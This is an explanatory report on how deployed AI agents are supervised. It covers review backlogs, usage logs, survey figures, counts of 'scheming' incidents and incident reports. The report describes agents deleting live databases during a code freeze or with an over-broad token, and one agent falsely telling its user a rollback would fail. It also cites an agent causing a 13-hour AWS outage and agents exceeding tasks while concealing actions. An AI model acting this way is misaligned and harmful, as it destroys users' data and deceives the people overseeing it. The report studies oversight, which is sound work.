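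*Agents of Chaos* had no control group. The researchers didn't give the same requests to human assistants or to similar agents with narrower access, so the study can't show how much worse the agents were than people or which safeguards would have prevented the failures. The researchers describe the work as exploratory and include some attempts that failed. The eleven selected cases show that such failures are possible in a realistic setting, but not how often they occur.

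### What short experiments leave out

Errors were far more common in these experiments than most firms would tolerate. A third of the coding tasks contained a hidden fault, and half of the web agent's answers in the final study were wrong. One programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues reported suspecting a trap after failing a task and then checking more carefully. A clerk at the retailer who sees one bad refund in fifty has less reason to stay alert, so real reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors.

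Low stakes, by contrast, probably made participants check less than they would in real work. Another programmer said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check serious work more. Companies can also train reviewers over months, give them familiar cases and back them up with spending limits and customer complaints. The participants had little of this. Most were volunteers with some programming knowledge, employees of a technology company or managers reviewing invented documents, and they worked for an hour or two at most.

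None of the experiments measured how quickly a person notices that a running agent has gone wrong and stops it, so they provide little direct evidence about the response gap. Participants mostly reviewed finished work, often with several minutes for each item, and still missed many errors. Someone watching a faster agent in real time would have less chance to look for evidence.

Most participants also dealt with one agent at a time, while the retailer's on-call employee has to watch five copies. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), researchers do not yet know how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

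## What measurements of deployed agents show

Companies that build or use AI agents keep detailed records of what the agents do, and a few have published figures from these records or given researchers access to them. The records cover months of real work, while most experiments last only an hour or two. But almost all of them come from software development, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

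### Code review at a company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, which the company measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to the shared code. After review, the developer merges the changes into that code. If they cause trouble later, someone can revert them, which means removing them. Because review comes before merging, it is a kind of prior approval.

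The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests written per month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

AI probably did not cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%, starting with a jump of about 12% and growing as the developer used AI more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates that were not statistically significant by the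 usual standard. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so there was little sign that people were splitting their work to hit the target.

Reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever the cause. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

Software also reviewed code at this company, producing about 38% of the entries in the review records. He and his colleagues identified the automated accounts by their names, email addresses and repetitive behaviour, and settled doubtful cases by hand. They then separated human reviews with a written comment from approvals without one.

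| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages are easy to misread because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 by April 2026. The number that people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to roughly 211, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to roughly 99.

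The reviewers behaved much as the queue model predicts for an overloaded team. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. For pull requests that received a written comment, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 hours, and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the 90th-percentile time peaked near 66 hours and then fell in early 2026, but only because fewer pull requests joined the queue for written comments. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

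He and colleagues tracked adoption and review within the same firm, and human review clearly fell behind. Whether the company's checking as a whole fell behind depends on how good the automated reviewers are, which researchers have only begun to evaluate.

He and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. It also had many repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022, where adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older repositories, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. A typical firm would probably gain less output, but it might lose as much review, or more, because a firm with fewer experienced reviewers could run short of them sooner.

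### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if people were approving bad code. He and colleagues also found that within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, with no extra burden of repairs.

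Several explanations are possible. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. The human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much, since even before the mandate more than half of them contained no comment. Or the faults may be there, but no one has reverted them.

A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to remove that change rather than patch it. Faults like the hidden ones in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues could go unnoticed in a company's code for months. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects that surface late, outages, and code that is hard to maintain. They add that safer changes may be more likely to carry the AI label.

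A failure rate can also fall while the number of failures grows. At April 2026 usage levels, AI had raised each developer's pull requests to an estimated 1.8 times the earlier number and reverts to 1.4 times. The share of pull requests that were reverted fell by about a fifth, but the company had 40% more failed changes per developer to notice and undo.

The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because a high rate could mean either that the code was good or that the reviewers were lenient, and this company's standard of review was changing. He and colleagues call the rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests not merged rose from 9% to 15%.

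This is fairly good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weak evidence about whether slower damage occurred. The company could learn more by having experienced developers examine a random sample of the code that nobody reviewed.

### Do organisations act as a brake?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined work records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI tools. They measured coding activity in commits, which are saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

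Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026), a trade-press article, reports a 741% increase in code written but only a 20% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

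They explain the gap by weak links. Software has to pass through several stages before anyone can use it, and the stages that still need people hold back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and anything well below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other. In a standard production formula, with AI effort A and human effort H given equal weight for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 means:

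output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human and AI effort both start at 1 and AI effort rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26% unless people also did more.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect something like this, since they think organisations absorb AI slowly. A slow final stage helps people find mistakes only if someone uses the extra time to look for them. Releases can also lag for reasons unrelated to caution. Developers may save their work more often with an agent, or put more changes into each release. Someone still has to decide what is worth building, and customers have to want it. Many GitHub projects have no organisation behind them that could slow releases.

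The company that He and colleagues studied shows the risk of treating slowness as a safeguard. It merged most of the extra code, and human review weakened.

The brake also works only where there is a release to hold back. There is none in the kitchenware example, where the refund agent sends payments straight to the customer's bank account.

### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, has published some of the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. For Claude Code, it measures how long each turn lasts, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

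The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined. These sessions are interactive, so they don't show how long agents run when no user is present.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents and other software. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. A Claude model judged each one from its context. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

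These figures are evidence against the most alarming view, that agents mostly take drastic actions with nobody watching, but they probably overstate human involvement. When Anthropic's staff checked the model's judgements, those that said no person was involved were nearly always right, while those that said a person was involved were sometimes wrong. The figures can also miss human involvement, because a customer's staff may review the work later, out of Anthropic's sight.

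Human involvement also seemed to fall as tasks became more complex, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where it might matter more. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

The 0.8% is an average over work that is nearly half software engineering, where most actions are easy to undo. Because the sample consists of individual tool calls, long coding jobs with many file edits also weigh heavily in it. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. If the refund agent makes six tool calls per case and the last one emails the customer, a sixth of its actions would be irreversible, about twenty times the average.

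### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Dana's consent fatigue could explain this increase, but so could justified trust or learning where the setting is. The figures count sessions, not requests, so they don't show how often users approve the requests they see or whether they read them first.

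Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, users move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The interruptions suggest that many experienced users are paying attention, although they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how often users stopped something harmful, or how long it took them.

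The agent also paused on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help a busy supervisor, but they depend on the agent recognising that it is unsure, and an agent confidently following a faulty returns policy would have no reason to stop.

Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These changes could mean that the agent improved and needed less help. But interventions would also fall if staff were watching less closely, and Claude itself judged whether tasks had succeeded.

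Anthropic sells the product it is measuring, and it recommends that regulators not require approval of every action. That would suit its business, though the argument may still be right. Anthropic is open about the weaknesses of its data, but the transcripts are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. A Claude model also did much of the classification. Because the data comes from one company's customers, the findings may not apply to agents built on other models.

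The figures are also going out of date. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Misbehaviour that people post online

Usage records show how people supervise agents, but not how often agents deceive them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for deception in conversations and screenshots that users had shared on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank where the three work, has since used the method to keep a running count called the Loss of Control Observatory.

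"Scheming" here means the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's developers or users intend. The count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be covert or against the user's wishes, so an agent that openly ignored an instruction would qualify.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.39 million posts from between October 2025 and March 2026. Each mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored those on a scale up to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence and behaviour that scheming explained better than ordinary error did. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents, of which 516 scored 5 and none scored 9. The only incident to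 score 8 involved an agent that publicly shamed a programmer for rejecting its code.

Two experts rated 52 posts to test the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. The model's figure may be slightly high, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose it from nine candidates for doing best on those same posts.

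Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. People were also talking about the subject more, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise with other trends on X. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The number of incidents per filtered post nearly tripled.

That comparison adjusts for increased discussion of AI but not for increased use of agents. Anthropic says that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, in the middle of the study. If agents did three times as much work in March as in October, a threefold rise in incidents would leave the rate per hour of work unchanged. Nobody has published the total hours agents worked, so it is impossible to tell whether they became more likely to misbehave.

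An incident enters the count only if a user notices it, finds it strange, takes a screenshot and posts it on X. Most of those recorded in 2026 came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). A hospital clerk who saw the same thing might not be allowed to post it, and a user who was successfully deceived would not know there was anything to post. The true number of incidents is therefore almost certainly higher. But strange stories attract attention, and some users may exaggerate or misread an ordinary error. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but this does not measure how often agents misbehave, because people rarely post screenshots of agents following instructions.

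Eastern Eye reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far. If the counting method stayed the same, the monthly count had fallen by June to about half its February and March level, then returned close to that level in July. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, reports that deception and misalignment were worsening. Its text is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence that incidents became more severe.

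METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled a stricter and much shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It has 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. That is encouraging for investigators, although a case in which an agent had erased the evidence would be much harder to find.

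### Counts of machine identities

Security companies often cite the number of machine identities as a sign that agents are out of control. One such ratio is 144 machine identities for every human one. The companies that publish these ratios usually sell software for managing machine identities, and they tend to base the ratios on their own customers' systems.

The ratio of machine identities to employees covers every kind of software account, and most of these have nothing to do with AI. At 144 to 1, a retailer with 60 employees would have 8,640 machine identities, including the accounts that run its nightly backups, connect its website to the warehouse and send its invoices. Nearly all of them could have existed before the retailer used any AI agents. The total also depends on whether the vendor counts credentials that expire after a few minutes.

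A high ratio suggests that a firm may struggle to keep track of its accounts, and that old permissions may remain for an agent to inherit. But it can't show how many agents the firm runs. If all five copies of the refund agent share one account, they add one machine identity to the total, and if they use Dana's login, they add none.

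## What surveys and interviews say about adoption and governance

Most of the evidence for the rollout gap comes from surveys in which managers describe their own firms. Okta's *AI at Work 2025* (2025), a survey of 260 executives for a company that sells identity software, found that 91% of organisations use AI agents and 10% have a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities. The 10% is widely repeated as the share with a strategy for managing agents, but non-human identities also include other accounts, such as those that run backups. The kitchenware retailer could have strict rules for its refund agent and still report having no such strategy because it has neglected its backup accounts.

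Okta itself has since loosened the wording. Smith (2026), in *Businesses at Work 2026*, reused the 2025 answers but described the 10% as organisations with a strategy for managing agents. Okta's *Businesses at Work Report 2026* still refers to non-human identities but omits "well-developed", which makes firms with half-finished strategies seem to have none.

Another pair of figures seems to be mixed up. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi write that organisations report 82% confidence in governing their agents but actively monitor only 47.1% of them. They credit a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, and Token Security, which sells identity software for agents. But in the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 82% is the share of organisations that discovered agents they hadn't known about.

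The 47% probably comes from Gravitee (2026), a seller of agent-management software, which reported that 47% of agents were *not* actively monitored or secured. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), which summarises a report with the same name as Gravitee's, reports that 82% of executives are confident that their policies protect against unauthorised agent actions. The confusion may have arisen because two figures happen to be 82%. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use 47.1% once for monitored agents and once for unmonitored ones.

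Other surveys asked different questions. Okta followed up with *AI Agents at Work 2026*. SANS Institute, a training organisation, surveyed security staff for its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026). The consultancies Deloitte and McKinsey asked about agents in *The State of AI in the Enterprise* and *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), respectively. The US Census Bureau, which has no product to sell, asks firms whether they use AI in any business function.

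| Survey and sponsor | Date | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | April–May 2025 | 260 executives, nine countries | Use of AI agents; a well-developed strategy for non-human identities | 91%; 10% |
| Okta | March 2026 | 292 executives, seven countries | Widespread or moderate use of agents; an established strategy guiding AI deployment | 92%; 53% |
| SANS Institute, with outside sponsors | Published March 2026 | Over 500 security professionals, 85% of them in the US | Use of "agentic AI or automations" that need credentials; use of each safeguard | 73%; none above 40% |
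| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Discovery of unknown agents in the past year; high confidence in visibility | 82%; 68% |
| Gravitee | Published February 2026 | 750 technology executives, US and UK | Share of agents not actively monitored or secured | 47% |
| Deloitte | August–September 2025 | 3,235 senior leaders at organisations "on the leading edge of AI" | A mature model for governing autonomous agents | 21% |
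| McKinsey | Published August 2026 | Firms with revenue above $1 billion | Scaling AI agents | 40% |
| US Census Bureau | July 2026 | US firms | Use of AI in any business function | 22% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Firm size accounts for part of the difference, because most US firms are small. For example, if 18 of 20 large firms and 202 of 980 small ones use AI, a survey of all 1,000 gives 22% and a survey of only the large ones gives 90%. Both figures are correct, but only the 22% describes firms in general.

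Okta's sample included companies of all sizes, so how it recruited respondents probably matters more than company size. In 2025, recruiters telephoned candidates first and sent the survey only to those with relevant experience. In 2026, 91% of the executives led or oversaw teams responsible for AI, so it is not surprising that 92% of the same group reported using agents.

The surveys also define agents differently. Okta asked in 2026, "To what extent is your organization currently using AI agents", and gave Microsoft Copilot as an example. Someone who uses Copilot only to draft emails isn't running an agent in the stricter sense. SANS counted "agentic AI or automations", so the retailer would have qualified because of its nightly backup program, years before it had a refund agent. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* gives the SANS figure as 74% but describes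 it as the share deploying "AI systems", omitting the automations.

The Census Bureau asks about any use of AI, not only agents, so the share of US firms that knowingly use agents can't be much higher than 22%. The true share could be higher if owners don't realise that their office software now contains an agent or that an employee has installed one.

Some comparisons set planned adoption against current governance. Deloitte contrasts the 74% of companies that plan to deploy agentic AI within two years with the 21% that have a mature governance model today. Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents* also reports that 23% already use agentic AI at least moderately. Comparing current use with current governance leaves a gap of only two percentage points, but this can also mislead, because the firms with mature governance may not be the ones using agents.

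SANS found that no single safeguard is used by more than 40% of organisations, but more than 40% may have at least one. If 40% required human approval, 40% kept audit trails and 40% confined agents to a sandbox, the share with at least one of these could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. If the 40% refers to all organisations, including those without agents, a single safeguard could cover as much as 55% of organisations with agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that nearly four in ten organisations require human approval for agents' actions, which the SANS instructor Richard Greene considers an encouraging start.

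### Sponsors and self-ratings

Okta, Token Security, Gravitee and Delinea all sell remedies for the problem their surveys describe. Biometric Update's *Pressure to adopt AI has led to critical security gaps for enterprises* reports that, in research for Delinea, 90% of organisations pressured security teams to loosen identity controls so that agents could start work.

A sponsor's commercial interest can influence which questions a survey includes and which results reach the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. Token Security paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questionnaire. The headline was about unknown agents. Further down, 66% of respondents said they had clear guardrails for agents, and only 13% reported running them fully autonomously. SANS also took sponsors' money, but according to the *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026), the sponsors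 had no part in the design, data collection or analysis.

*Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Gravitee's June 2026 finding of 7,239,650 agents at US and UK businesses, 2,445,553 of them fully autonomous. These totals deserve particular caution because the 750 respondents can't have counted every agent in two countries. Gravitee presumably scaled up their estimates, so a few very large answers could have had a big effect. Gravitee calls an agent fully autonomous if it can decide and act without approval. Even with good logs and spending limits, the refund agent would qualify because it pays up to $200 by itself.

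Words such as "mature" and "confident" cause a different problem, because respondents are assessing their own work. In Okta's 2026 survey, 96% of executives were confident that their identity systems could secure non-human identities. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey for the identity company Strata, only 18% of respondents were "highly confident" that theirs could manage agent identities. The word "highly" explains some of the difference. Okta also found that 65% of executives thought their AI policies were very clear, but only 43% of office workers agreed. Executives have a reason to make their own departments look good, but survey sponsors have a reason to make governance look weak, and it is hard to know which bias is larger.

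Survey results vary even when the questions are about events. In a survey for the security company Zenity, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Five days later, the Alliance's survey for Token Security put agent-related incidents at 65%. Gravitee's figure was 88%, but that included suspected incidents. Okta's was 58% for AI-related security issues of any kind, including close calls.

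Lacking a policy also doesn't necessarily mean that an organisation has suffered a loss. Knight Capital's router failed even though the company had written down, reviewed and certified its controls. A retailer with no AI strategy but a firm limit on hourly refunds may be safer than one with a long strategy document and no such limit.

### Where independent sources agree

The best-supported finding is that organisations' inventories of their agents are weak. In the survey for Token Security, 82% of organisations had found unknown agents and 68% were highly confident in their visibility of agents, so at least half were in both groups. Finding an unknown agent shows that the earlier list was incomplete, though it can also be a good sign, because firms that don't look for unknown agents won't find them.

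Other evidence supports this. Among the 492 office workers in Okta's 2026 survey, all of whom used AI, 52% had used an AI tool at work without approval. The share ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also cite a US Government Accountability Office review of the AI inventories at 20 federal agencies, which found that only five had comprehensive data on every use. Both findings concern AI in general, but an organisation that can't list all the AI tools it uses will probably have trouble listing its agents too.

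Strategies and guidelines also seem to be more common than controls that operate while an agent runs. About half of the executives in Okta's survey reported an AI strategy. In the Token Security survey, two-thirds of respondents reported guardrails, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. When an agent exceeded its permitted scope, 38% required human approval, 24% required a log entry and 11% blocked the action automatically. According to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, a survey by the consultancy EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium found that 38% of organisations monitored AI traffic from end to end and 17% monitored exchanges between agents.

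Many firms also still give agents shared or borrowed logins. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note in which 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. In the same note, 68% couldn't reliably distinguish an agent's activity from a person's in their logs. The note draws on sponsored surveys with different methods, and Stojan advises caution. Still, it takes less judgement to say whether an agent has its own account than whether governance is mature.

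The surveys give less support to the idea that most firms let agents run without people. In the Token Security survey, 53% let agents do low-risk tasks autonomously and had people review riskier actions, and another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. Anthropic's usage records also suggested that people were involved in most of what agents did.

### Is the gap widening?

Showing that the gap between adoption and governance is widening would require surveying comparable firms about both more than once. Okta came close to doing this, and it describes the rise in the share with a strategy, from 10% in 2025 to 53% in 2026, as significant progress. However, the 2025 figure is for strategies on non-human identities, while the 2026 figure is for strategies on AI deployment in general.

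Answers to one of its governance questions changed much less. In 2025, 32% of executives said their organisation always governed its digital workforce as strictly as its human one, and in 2026 the share was 34%. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about eight percentage points. The recruiting company and the mix of countries also changed between the two years, which could affect the comparison. Reported use of agents rose from 91% to 92%, but this share was already close to its maximum, and it would not reflect even a tenfold increase in the number of agents each firm runs.

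Adoption has better repeated measurements. McKinsey found that the share of large firms scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau's adoption figure rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, using the same question each time.

Adoption can also fall. In a quarterly KPMG survey of 130 senior US executives, cited in Vishnyakova's *Context Engineering* (2026), agent deployment rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, then dropped to 26% in the fourth. Vishnyakova links the drop to a shift from pilots to production-grade systems, though the executives may also have become stricter about what they counted as deployment. If firms were withdrawing pilots they couldn't manage, the drop supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations slow adoption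 on their own.

An annual study of data breaches by IBM and the Ponemon Institute gives the clearest sign that governance is getting worse. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi report that five of the six governance controls the study measured in both 2025 and 2026 became less common. The share of organisations that required IT approval before deploying AI fell from 45% to 38%. But the study covers organisations that had suffered a breach, and the sample may change from year to year. If the 2026 sample included more firms that were new to AI and had few controls, these shares would fall even if no firm had dropped a control.

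The gap between adoption and governance is plausibly widening, since adoption is growing on several measures and at least one study found controls becoming rarer. To be more certain, researchers would need to revisit the same firms each year, count their agents, and check whether each agent has an owner and whether someone can shut it down.

### Governance by separate approvals

Interviews can help explain why governance falls behind. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, June 2025) reports on interviews with six German officials, each from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal). The researchers found the officials through a certificate course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so the group was probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

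The officials' agencies had separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which could veto projects. Project teams consulted these units at specific points, such as when they started a project, used a new kind of data, moved from trial to prototype or added a feature. Oversight generally stopped once a unit had approved the work. Governance was mostly well established only where the law required it, and just one official mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority.

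That arrangement works reasonably well for software that doesn't change between approvals. But an agent keeps producing new events that may need attention, and consulting another unit about each one would take far too long. The officials' agencies already found such consultations slow and costly for ordinary projects.

Suppose the retailer's security team approves the refund agent before launch. Three months later, someone makes the faulty edit to the returns policy from the earlier example. Nobody tells the security team, because the edit isn't a new project, a new kind of data or a new feature. A stricter list of triggers might have caught it, but if every change to a document the agent reads required approval, the security team would soon have a backlog.

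Agents also work across departments. The refund agent uses customer messages, warehouse records and the payment system, each of which may belong to a different team. A data-protection specialist can judge whether the agent should be allowed to read an address but may not know whether a customer should get a refund for a cracked kettle.

For these reasons, Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the responsibility has to move to the operating departments, whose work the agent does. Most of the officials they interviewed agreed. Staff in the returns department see the agent's decisions every day, can recognise a bad one, and can act without first arranging a meeting with another unit.

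This will be difficult because, the interviewed officials said, staff outside digital units often had few digital skills and heavy workloads, so they saw extra oversight duties as a burden. Schmitz and colleagues also worry that people who work with an agent all day may let it influence their judgement, as the analysts in Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's experiment did. They therefore want a central team to coordinate governance and keep some oversight, with specialists to test agents before launch and audit them occasionally. They also recommend that non-technical staff help design the displays, so that a returns clerk sees which claims look wrong rather than a list of software calls.

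Some officials said that project teams cut back their plans or censored themselves before a compliance unit saw the plans. Projects went better when the agencies put governance specialists on the project team or let AI specialists from different units work together informally.

Six interviews in one country can't show how common these problems are. The officials mainly described how their agencies governed existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are partly a forecast. Private firms may also reorganise more easily than public agencies, which have to follow administrative law.

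Some of the same difficulties do appear in companies, though. When Okta asked office workers why they used unapproved AI tools, 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. According to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, a 2026 report by the compliance assessor Schellman found that 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the chief information officer, who often couldn't halt a deployment when a risk emerged.

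## What incident reports show about damage and response times

Incident reports describe what happened when an agent went wrong, in a few cases with times to the minute, while surveys record how well managers think they could stop one. An organisation can lose time noticing the harm, stopping the agent, working out whose agent it was and telling the people affected. The loss formula for the kitchenware retailer included only the time until the agent stopped, but some of the longest delays in 2026 came after that.

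### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. He had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. The agent deleted his live database anyway, using the access that Replit's platform gave it.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. In a post of 18 July, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all, although Fortune describes the recovery as manual. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. A rollback also reverses the user's own edits, according to a description that The Stack quotes.

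Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Before that, the agent could still access the live data during Lemkin's freeze, so the freeze worked only if the agent followed the instruction.

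PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor had deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the firm's cloud provider, Railway, wiped the backups along with the main database. The agent used a token it had found while trying to fix a login problem. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the firm had not realised how much that token allowed.

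The Verge advises caution because some of the details came from the chatbot itself. Crane also had a reason to blame his suppliers, since the powerful token belonged to his own firm. But Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly helped to restore the data, which makes it hard to doubt that the deletion happened. The account of Cooper's help comes from ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a weak source that dates the event to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. It also reports that PocketOS needed 30 hours to resume business, and that Cooper helped to recover data within an hour of joining the discussion. If both figures are right, much of the 30 hours may have passed before Cooper got involved.

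The database was deleted in nine seconds, too quickly for any alert to save it. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the loss, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made it minor. The headline overstates how much the agent's speed mattered. An employee would probably have hesitated first, but with the same token she could have deleted the data about as quickly.

### Thirteen hours at Amazon

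The Financial Times reported that an AI agent caused a 13-hour outage of a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. According to TechRadar's summary of the story, *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, fix a problem by itself. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report.

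Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the fault affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a person typing commands.

Both accounts could be true. The access settings explain how Kiro was able to cause the outage, but not why it took the action that did. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the approval from a colleague that is normally required. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions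 than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which addresses the missing second check that employees had described, whether the cause is called user error or AI error.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident. The Decoder reports that several employees confirmed an incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's tools, and that a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so an incident may have happened elsewhere in the company.

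The service was down for thirteen hours, but the length of the outage may have little to do with how fast Kiro acted. Without Amazon's internal report, outsiders can't tell how much of that time was spent detecting the fault and how much repairing it.

### A stranger's place in a gym class

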